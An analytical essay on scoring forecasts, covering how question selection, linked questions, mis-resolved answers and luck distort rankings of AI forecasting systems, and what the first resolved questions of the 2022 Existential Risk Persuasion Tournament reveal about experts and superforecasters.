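Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect by simulating a quantity that could represent a storm's strength. A third of its variance is predictable. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and states the correct distribution for the rest. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but always forecasts too high by 2.5 times the quantity's standard deviation. The table gives their average logarithmic penalties.

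| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Extreme outcomes usually include a large unpredictable part, so even a perfect forecaster will have predicted something milder. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's average prediction was 0.67 and the extremist's was 3.17, so the extremist was slightly closer. If most of the variation were predictable, the perfect forecaster would also be the best on the extreme cases. Judging forecasters only on extreme cases is therefore most misleading for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes.

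*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that reviews its sales forecast only on days when it runs out of strawberries by midday. Even a calibrated forecast will look too low on those days, so a forecaster who expects such reviews has a reason to exaggerate.

Evaluators can avoid the bias by grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome, as a calibration check does. If they care most about extremes, they can also use a proper scoring rule that puts more weight on high values of the quantity, whether or not such values occur. Under one such rule, which counts only the range above the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster's penalty is 0.018, the unconditional forecaster's is 0.019, and the extremist's is 0.575.

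Such a rule doesn't make up for a lack of extreme events. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that tests using these weighted rules were generally no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests using ordinary scores. When one of two competing forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the observations, as the logarithmic score does, so discarding the ordinary cases loses evidence about which forecaster is better.

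## Scoring AI systems as forecasters on mixed and linked questions

CSEP's models all forecast the same kind of event. Researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on far more varied events. A typical test has a few hundred yes-or-no questions about elections, wars, share prices or product releases. The model gives a probability for each, and the evaluator averages the Brier scores.

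The quickest test uses questions whose answers are already known but postdate the model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how such answers can leak. Someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on questions with known answers can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set and at least 10 percent in another leaked their answers this way. Tests that use questions about future events are more trustworthy.

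### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main live test that includes skilled humans. According to Epoch AI, the test combines "market" questions from prediction markets with "dataset" questions generated automatically from databases. The humans are superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 they were still ahead of every model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025).

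By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* notes that the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first.

On 5 September an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The win does not show that AI can beat Metaculus's professional forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that those professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by someone who works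 with an AI forecasting company, likens recent tournaments to exhibition matches. The leading systems are mostly specialised, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) puts general-purpose models about six months behind them.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) challenges the claim of parity on ForecastBench because the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, under time pressure, while AI systems now answer different ones. ForecastBench corrects for difficulty, but the comparison is still partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. A finding that the two groups are "statistically indistinguishable" may also mean only that there were too few questions to detect a difference.

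The best AI systems are probably close to skilled humans on ordinary questions. It is much harder to tell from an average Brier score whether they are as good on rare events.

### How the mix of questions decides the ranking

Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 questions, half about events with a 50 percent base rate and half about events with a 5 percent base rate. Suppose Rosa knows exactly which of the rare events will happen but says 50 percent for every other question. Evan says 5 percent for every rare event but does better than chance on the questions with a 50 percent base rate, where his Brier score is 0.15.

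We need to know more about Evan's forecasts to work out his logarithmic score. Suppose he is calibrated and forecasts either 82 or 18 percent on each even question, which gives the required Brier score.

| | Rosa | Evan |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, rare half | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Brier, even half | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Brier, all questions | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Logarithmic, rare half | 0 | 0.199 |
| Logarithmic, even half | 0.693 | 0.477 |
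| Logarithmic, all questions | 0.347 | 0.338 |

Evan clearly wins under the Brier score, even though Rosa has perfect foresight on the questions where he has none. Under the logarithmic score they nearly tie, but only because Evan knows a little about every even question. If he knew 20 of the 50 answers for certain and nothing about the other 30, his Brier score would be the same, but his logarithmic score over all 100 questions would be 0.307.

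The ranking also depends on how many questions of each kind there are. With Evan's forecasts of 82 and 18 percent, Rosa wins under the logarithmic score if at least 53 of the 100 questions are about rare events. Under the Brier score, she needs at least 68. With 53 to 67 such questions, the two scores rank the forecasters differently. If the rare events had a base rate of 1 percent, Rosa would need at least 80 questions about them under the logarithmic score and 91 under the Brier score.

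Paleka and colleagues go further and claim that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40 percent chances from 60 percent ones. Their own example doesn't support so strong a claim. Telling 40 from 60 percent improves the Brier score on near-even questions by only 0.01, while perfect foresight improves it by 0.0475 on events with a 5 percent base rate. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the claim holds only for base rates below about 1 percent.

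The mix of questions in real tests is largely a by-product of where the questions come from. In one breakdown of ForecastBench, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflict. Some of these asked whether a type of event would be more frequent than usual in a country, and others asked whether it would be more than ten times as frequent, which presumably rarely resolves as yes. Another 509 asked whether a share price or similar figure would rise, which is close to a coin toss. Changing the proportions of these question types changes how much each kind of skill counts.

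*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares the Brier scores of a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater with those of superforecasters and prediction market prices. The comparison shows how much the choice of questions can matter.

| Questions | AI system | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 498 from ForecastBench | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | |
| 76 of these, from prediction markets | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
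| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.1258 | | 0.1106 |

Under the same scoring rule, the system beat the market on one set of questions and lost to it on the other. The system had seen the market price for the 76 questions, but it still scored 0.085 without that price. Seventy-six questions are too few to settle much, but the more likely explanation for the difference in results is that prices in busy markets are harder to beat. If so, saying that a system is "better than the market" means little without naming the market.

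### Betting on one scenario

Many questions in a test can depend on one event. In September 2024, a forecaster answering questions about American policy in 2025 had to allow for two possible election winners. An honest forecaster would average over both outcomes, but one who wanted to finish first would do better to assume one winner and answer every question accordingly.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coin tosses. A hidden fair coin decides whether every later toss has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. The honest forecaster says 50 percent each time, which is correct given what she knows. One gambler always says two-thirds and another always says one-third. Whichever way the hidden coin lands, the expected logarithmic penalty per toss is 0.64 for one gambler, 0.69 for the honest forecaster and 0.87 for the other gambler. Averaged over both scenarios, her penalty is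 the lowest, since each gambler averages 0.75, but in either scenario one gambler is expected to beat her. She comes first about 18 percent of the time with 20 tosses and only about 4 percent with 100. Adding questions lowers her chances because the gambler whose forecast matches the scenario becomes less likely to lose by bad luck.

When the shared event is rare, a forecaster who rules it out will usually outscore one who gives the correct probability. Suppose 100 questions depend on a technical advance that has a 5 percent chance of occurring. If it occurs, each answer has an even chance of being yes. If it doesn't, all the answers are no. The correct probability for each question is therefore 2.5 percent. A forecaster who always says zero gets a better Brier score than one who says 2.5 percent in 95 percent of such tournaments, although his expected penalty is higher (0.0250 against 0.0244).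 The same happens under the logarithmic score if he says 0.1 percent instead of zero. So a good record on a hundred linked questions may show only that the shared event didn't occur.

People do bet like this. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. They don't know whether language models do the same, and doubt that current ones are consistent enough to do it. But even without any intent, if developers enter many systems with different biases, the one whose bias happens to match events will come top, and its score will overstate its ability.

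Links between questions also make calibration checks unreliable. When 100 cardinals choose a pope from among themselves, a forecaster who gives each a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated whoever wins. Another forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to each of the rest. She looks badly calibrated because 20 percent of her favourites won, not 10 percent. Yet she has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, and the better logarithmic score, 0.032 against 0.056.

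### Wrongly resolved questions

Judgments about how a question turned out are sometimes wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite disputed decisions on the prediction market Polymarket, and error rates of 1 to 5 percent when an AI search tool judged outcomes in their own earlier work.

They analyse a case in which each answer has the same chance η of being recorded the wrong way round, and true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who states the true probabilities has an expected logarithmic penalty of ½ + η. She can lower it by never stating a probability below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above one minus that amount. If 5 percent of answers are recorded wrongly, the best floor and ceiling are 9.1 and 90.9 percent, and together they lower her expected penalty from 0.550 to 0.545.

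That is a small gain, but few events in this model are rare. If 1,000 questions each have a true probability of 0.1 percent, and 1 percent of the recorded answers are wrong, about 11 questions will be recorded as yes, and about 10 of those will be errors. A forecaster who says 1.1 percent for each question will score better than one who correctly says 0.1 percent.

The Brier score has the same problem, because any strictly proper score rewards forecasting the probability of the *recorded* answer. When the true probability was 1 percent, Anna's forecast of 0.1 percent beat Ben's 2.5 percent under the Brier score. If more than about 0.3 percent of answers were recorded wrongly, Ben would win under that score too.

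These figures assume that errors are equally likely in both directions, which may be too pessimistic for many rare events. For example, people are unlikely to record a great earthquake that didn't happen. Such mistakes are more likely with vaguely worded questions, such as whether people will "widely attribute" a disaster to an AI system.

### Luck, skill and the tournament paradox

Even with correct answers and unrelated questions, the best forecaster often doesn't win. MacKay separates luck from skill with a little algebra. Let p be the true probability, q the forecast, and X either 1 or 0 for the outcome. The forecaster's Brier penalty exceeds that of someone who states p by

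(q − p)(q + p − 2X).

The average of this is (q − p)², which measures skill. Its standard deviation is 2|q − p|√(p(1 − p)), which measures luck. Over N independent questions, the luck in the average score shrinks by a factor of √N and the skill doesn't. The two are equal when

N = 4p(1 − p)/(q − p)².

If a forecaster says 60 percent when the true probability is 50, it takes 100 questions for the expected score gap between them and a forecaster who gives the true probability to equal one standard deviation. This is the source of MacKay's 16 percent chance that the worse forecaster scores better. If the forecaster says 2 percent when the true probability is 1, the gap takes about 400 questions to reach one standard deviation and about 1,600 to reach two.

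Nobody knows p, so MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two fallible forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference in their average scores over N questions is at most δ/√N. With 100 questions and a typical difference of 10 percentage points, that bound is 0.01, so a lead of less than 0.02, or two standard deviations, could easily be luck. The bound holds only for independent questions and is too small for linked ones.

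Adding contestants makes it harder to identify the best forecaster. In a 2021 paper that MacKay cites, David Aldous described a "prediction tournament paradox" in which the better of two forecasters will probably beat the other, but the winner of a large tournament need not be among the best. Suppose one contestant knows that each of 100 independent events has a 50 percent probability. Her twenty rivals are each wrong by 10 percentage points on every question, too high or too low at random. By exact calculation, any one rival has a 14 percent chance of beating her and a 5 percent chance of tying, but the chance that at least one of them beats her is about 95 percent.

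A leaderboard that compares many AI systems with a single human score can also reward luck. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster remarks that, given enough evaluations, some system will pass the human score by chance. Three AI systems finishing in the top five of the Metaculus Cup is harder to explain by luck than one would be. But systems built on the same language models may have made the same forecasts, so their results may not be independent.

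Contestants who know the standings also have reasons to submit forecasts they don't believe. MacKay expects those just behind the leader to take wild chances in the last few matches. He became more cautious to protect his own lead, and found that his probabilities then nearly matched the bookmakers'. Collecting every forecast before the tournament starts prevents contestants from reacting to the standings, but they can still bet on one scenario from the outset.

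### Remedies and what they cost

#### More questions

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that an 80 percent chance of detecting a true Brier advantage of 0.02 over market prices requires about 350 resolved questions, and an advantage of 0.01 requires about four times as many. Prediction markets produce a limited supply of good questions, so some researchers use language models to write more from news reports. But the news mostly covers things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 model on one such set of questions, without giving it any news, and it chose the right answer from four options up to 80 percent of the time.

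More questions about the same election barely increase the effective sample size. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that any one election affects only one period. This is the only way to directly expose a forecaster who bets on scenarios. In live tests, it requires waiting, perhaps for years, and by then developers will have replaced the system.

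#### Separate scores for rare and common events

Reporting scores by base-rate band would show that Rosa is better on rare events and Evan is better on questions near even odds. The organiser must sort the questions by something known beforehand, such as a market price, because sorting by outcome would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

The drawback is that this leaves little evidence about forecasts of rare events, which matter most here. Fifty independent questions with a 5 percent base rate will produce an average of 2.5 events, with an 8 percent chance of none. At a base rate of 1 percent, the chance of none is 61 percent.

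#### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators can also keep the score and correct its margin of error. They put questions with a common cause in the same cluster and let the clusters, instead of the questions, count as independent. For each question, they take the difference between the two forecasters' scores, less the average difference. If D_g is the sum of these amounts in cluster g, the standard error of the average difference is about

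√(Σ D_g²) / N.

The 1,610 questions about heavily traded markets come from only 322 markets, each of which Alur and colleagues used on five dates. If the score differences within each market were perfectly correlated, treating all the questions as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

But someone has to choose the clusters, and that choice can determine whether a lead counts as significant. The formula also needs a fair number of clusters. If one election affects every question, there is a single cluster and no way to estimate the error from the data.

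#### Sequential tests

Leaderboards update constantly, so people are tempted to announce a winner as soon as the difference looks significant, which makes false alarms more likely. The betting test that Henzi and Ziegel proposed avoids this problem, but it tests whether one forecaster is at least as good as another at *every* point in time, so a rejection shows only that the other was sometimes better. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method for estimating the average difference instead. The method gives a range for that average after each event, and with 95 percent probability all the ranges contain the true average, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

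The method makes no assumption about how events depend on earlier ones. It compares each score difference with the difference one should have expected just before the event, given everything that had already happened. The gaps between actual and expected differences average zero even when the events are linked.

This protection requires a lot of data. Choe and Ramdas compared the website FiveThirtyEight with bookmakers' odds on 25,165 baseball games, and the bookmakers' lead became clear only after about 10,000 games. The main results also need a score with a limited range, such as the Brier score, and the logarithmic score needs a different version of the method. Henzi and Ziegel's test loses further power when forecasters must answer new questions before the old ones resolve, which is usually the case in AI tests.

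Validity under dependence also doesn't remove the advantage of betting on a scenario. In the coin example, the hidden coin has fallen before the first toss. If it favours heads, the gambler who says two-thirds is closer than the honest forecaster to the probability of heads on every toss. Choe and Ramdas's method would eventually show, correctly for those tosses, that he forecast better. It couldn't show that he had only guessed how the hidden coin fell, because the record contains just one toss of that coin.

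## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its first resolved questions

Forecasts of global catastrophe have the same problem as the hidden coin, because there will only ever be one twenty-first century to check them against. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, collected such forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the two numbers, but its own table counts 88 superforecasters on the AI questions.)

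In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could find no systematic survey of this kind. Many people relied on the personal estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*. Karger adds that most evidence about how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20 and 80 percent, so it offers little guidance on events whose probability may be one in a thousand or one in a million.

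### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these teams into mixed ones. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised its own again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote more than five million words.

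Everyone forecast the main risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The organisers paid for accuracy. Because they couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

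| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

As with Anna and Ben, the size of the disagreement depends on whether we measure it in percentage points or as a ratio. The experts' probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but the difference is only 0.02 percentage points. For catastrophe by 2100, the difference is almost 10 points, but the ratio is less than 6.

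The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 9 percent. For extinction, the medians were 6 and 1 percent. But both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004 percent. Unlike AI, natural causes have a historical record, and Karger suggests that the groups agreed on them because that record gives a reasonable base rate.

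Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and payments for persuasive arguments. The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups' views closer together.

### What survival can teach

The superforecasters gave a 99.99 percent probability that no AI catastrophe would happen by 2030, and the experts gave 99.65 percent. If none happens, the likelihood ratio (99.99/99.65) will be 1.003, which measures how strongly the outcome favours the superforecasters. The table repeats this calculation for later dates. Its last column shows how many independent questions of the same kind would have to pass without an event before the record favoured the superforecasters by 20 to 1.

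| Nothing happens | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe by 2030 | 99.99% | 99.65% | 1.003 | 880 |
| No catastrophe by 2050 | 99.27% | 95% | 1.045 | 68 |
| No catastrophe by 2100 | 97.87% | 88% | 1.112 | 28 |
| No extinction by 2100 | 99.62% | 97% | 1.027 | 112 |

Someone who started out undecided between the two groups would put a 50.1 percent probability on the superforecasters being right if the world reached 2030 safely, 51.1 percent if it reached 2050 safely and 52.7 percent if it reached 2100 safely. These periods overlap, so she can't multiply their likelihood ratios to get stronger evidence.

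For extinction, the number needed comes from

ln 20 / ln(0.9962/0.97) = 112.4.

The forecasts cover 78 years, so observing 112 such periods in a row would take about 8,700 years, even if every period were independent and equally dangerous. Asking about more countries or more kinds of AI system wouldn't supply the missing evidence, because one bad outcome could affect them all, so the effective sample size would stay close to one.

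An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts by 35 to 1 if it happened by 2030 and by about 7 to 1 if it happened by 2050. But the experts gave it only a 5 percent chance of happening by 2050, so both groups expected to learn very little from waiting.

Extinction is different because probably nobody would score the forecasts afterwards, even though the tournament's definition allows for up to 4,999 survivors. Any record of extinction forecasts that people can examine therefore contains only non-events, and a forecast of zero gets the best score under every proper scoring rule. The record would look like this whether the true risk was 0.38 percent, 3 percent or considerably more.

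#### Medians are not people

These calculations treat each group's median as one person's forecast, which can be misleading. Suppose three experts put the risk of extinction at 1, 3 and 50 percent. Their median of 3 percent implies a 97 percent chance of survival, but the average chance of survival they give is only 82 percent. For someone who thought each of the three equally likely to be right, survival would favour the superforecasters' median over the expert group by a ratio of 1.21 instead of 1.03.

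Medians for different questions may also be inconsistent with each other. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 1 percent for extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The same people's median without that condition was 0.225 percent. Yet the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI, which the tournament defined by a list of capabilities, was 2060.

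If the two definitions meant the same thing, someone who gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060, and extinction a 1 percent chance if it did, would have to put the probability of extinction at 0.5 percent or more. The different definitions may explain some of the gap, but it is also possible that no individual held this combination of views.

### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. These shorter-run questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

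The two groups were almost equally accurate. A companion article, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups of participants. This difference, roughly that between the 50th and 57th percentiles, was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

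Individual participants didn't beat two very simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend rule.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

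| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If we treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score on these four questions is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. The experts did clearly better, but both groups did worse than someone who answered 50 percent each time, which would have scored 0.25.

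By contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

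In all these cases, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which helped them on climate technology and hurt them on AI. The two groups may therefore have tied overall because these effects happened to cancel out across the questions that resolved first. A different mix of questions could have produced a winner, as it could for Rosa and Evan.

### What the results say about long-run risk

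#### Four AI outcomes with one cause

If the four AI outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios in the table would put the experts ahead by about 65 to 1, an impressive lead for such a short record.

But the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four results, much as one recession can cause many defaults. In the extreme case, any AI able to reach the gold-medal standard would also achieve the other three results. The probability of all four is then the probability of the gold medal, and the ratio is only 3.7 to 1. The true ratio is probably in between. To calculate it, we would need each group's probability that all four results would occur, which the separate forecasts don't provide.

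The article also presents these results as surprises. Choosing questions because their outcomes were surprising favours forecasters who expected more change, which is another instance of the forecaster's dilemma. The climate results show that expecting more change did not generally lead to better forecasts.

Even so, the 3.7 to 1 ratio from one mathematics contest is far more evidence than a century of survival could provide, although it is evidence about a different matter.

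#### Progress and harm

Forecasting a catastrophe requires judgements that forecasting a gold medal does not, and none of the four benchmark results tests them. According to Karger, participants argued about whether developers could make AI systems follow human values, whether people would give dangerous systems real power, and how an AI could kill nearly everyone. On the last question, Hadshar lists sceptical points, such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places, and replies, such as the possible use of engineered pathogens.

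In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and the experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. So even if the benchmark results had convinced everyone that AGI was coming by 2070, the experts' figure would probably still have been roughly six times the superforecasters'. The ratio without the assumption was about nine, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

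This comparison has weaknesses. Only 21 to 23 experts answered these questions, and the survey defined extinction differently from the tournament. AGI in 2030 might also be more dangerous than AGI in 2069, so someone who now expects it earlier could reasonably give a higher estimate than she did in the survey.

#### Good scores for saying that little will change

The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and the trend rule did well partly because many quantities kept moving slowly in the same direction. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, a low probability scores well whether it came from knowledge or habit, so several dozen such questions can't distinguish a careful sceptic from someone who always says no.

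The success of the simple rules also shows the danger of using short-run scores to judge forecasts of long-run risk. World population has been rising for centuries, so both rules imply that humanity will not die out by 2100. Few people would conclude that the risk is zero just because the rules did well on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. The same caution applies to a person with a good score. Buyers of mortgage securities learned that a track record on one task is a guide to another only if both need the same skills.

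#### No link between accuracy and worry

The organisers hoped to find out whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to how worried they were about the long run. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared each group's median risk estimates for 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

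The lack of a significant correlation between skill and worry does not show that the two are unrelated. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be significant at the usual level. Among the 30 AI experts alone, it has to be at least about 0.36. Luck also makes real correlations look smaller. If luck accounts for 70 percent of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry will appear as about 0.16, which could easily fail to reach significance.

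Two opposite effects may also have cancelled out. Someone inclined to expect little change would tend to score well on slow-moving questions and badly on AI benchmarks, and would probably give low estimates of existential risk. With enough questions of both kinds, the overall correlation between accuracy and risk estimates could be near zero even if each kind showed a correlation. Calculating the correlation separately for AI and other questions could reveal this, but the AI result would depend on a handful of linked outcomes.

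Even a strong correlation would not answer the main question, which is whether skill at short-run forecasting carries over to questions about 2100. If the best short-run forecasters had all said 0.1 percent, we would know only what people with that skill believe.

### The case for trusting each group

Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting real questions accurately, and most of the experts have no comparable record. The superforecasters also had less reason to start out worried, since people who make a career of studying a danger probably thought it serious to begin with. According to a comment that cites the full report, posted below the institute's announcement, 42 percent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have given similar answers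 partly because they had read and discussed the same things.

Dropouts could have made this worse. According to another comment, 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out. The comment also suggests that experts who volunteered for months of debate about human extinction were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. This suggestion is speculation, but the organisers acknowledged that the experts were not a representative sample of their fields.

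Karger and colleagues offer another reason for doubt. Participants who were very worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when results are less likely to embarrass them. This explanation fits the data, but the pattern doesn't establish it, because someone who thinks that only much more advanced systems will be dangerous would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

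The case for the experts is partly that superforecasters earned their reputation on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. Such questions usually have precedents, but a new technology that could exceed human abilities has few. Experts also have more relevant knowledge, and on the four AI outcomes they assigned two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did to what happened. If sceptics underestimated AI because they assumed it would keep disappointing people, the same assumption may have lowered their estimates of risk.

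The estimates for natural risks provide some further support, because experts who were simply bad at handling small probabilities should have overstated the danger from asteroids too, and these experts didn't. However, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. An AI specialist has no special knowledge of pandemics, so a general sense of how fragile the world is may explain part of the disagreement in both groups.

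On the evidence so far, the experts seem better than the superforecasters at predicting how fast AI will advance. This does not show that the experts' 3 percent is a better estimate of extinction risk than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, and nothing in the superforecasters' record shows that their estimate is better.

### Percentages or odds

The comparison also assumes that participants could express their beliefs accurately in very small numbers. When the organisers asked members of the public about the chance of extinction, the median answer was 5 percent if they asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million if they asked for odds in the form "1 in so many". The second figure is lower by a factor of about 750,000, rounded to six orders of magnitude in the discussion below the announcement.

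The versions also differed in the familiar probabilities they gave as examples, so the change of format may not explain the whole difference in answers. A respondent who sees percentages may think of the range from 1 to 99 and use 1 percent to mean "almost impossible", while one who has just read the odds of a very rare accident may think of a much smaller number. Either way, many people seem to have felt that extinction was unlikely without having a number in mind until someone asked.

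Results from earlier surveys were just as unstable. *The case for reducing existential risk* describes a survey in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years was 1 in 10 million. Three repeats gave higher figures, the highest being 1 in 100, which is 100,000 times the original estimate.

No record could show which format gave the better forecasts, because survival is only 1.05 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 15 million as it is if the risk is 5 percent. The difference still matters a great deal for decisions. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent is clearly worth taking if the risk is 5 percent, but not if it is 1 in 15 million.

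We don't know whether the tournament's own participants would have reacted in the same way. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but as another commenter replied, the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still be large. It would then be a factor of 750 instead of 750,000, while the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of 8. Until someone repeats the experiment with experts and superforecasters, we can't rule out that the wording of the question matters more than the choice of group.

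The smallest forecasts deserve the most suspicion. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and it's hard to see what experience would let anyone tell that from one in a hundred thousand. The definition of extinction adds to the difficulty, because it requires eight billion people to be reduced to 5,000, a loss of 99.99994 percent. Some participants may have been estimating the chance of losing 99 percent, which would leave 80 million alive.

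Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked to think about the event. Morris also describes an argument for extreme caution, which holds that if forecasters can't tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, governments should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger. A reader objected that forecasters probably err mostly upward, since people rarely think in hundred-millionths and will say 0.001 percent when they mean something much smaller. If so, the argument would make governments too cautious.

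The institute planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known, and to ask them for comparisons instead of numbers, such as whether a risk is greater than that of being struck by lightning. Simulations could show whether forecasters can handle small probabilities in general, but not whether their probabilities for AI risk are right.

### The questions due in 2030

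The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Like the benchmark questions, this one concerns progress rather than harm, and its result depends on one man's judgement.

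Many of the other questions will help less in comparing the two groups' accuracy. For example, both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. When two forecasters give an outcome the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not it happens. Morris acknowledges that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the risks those questions were meant to predict.

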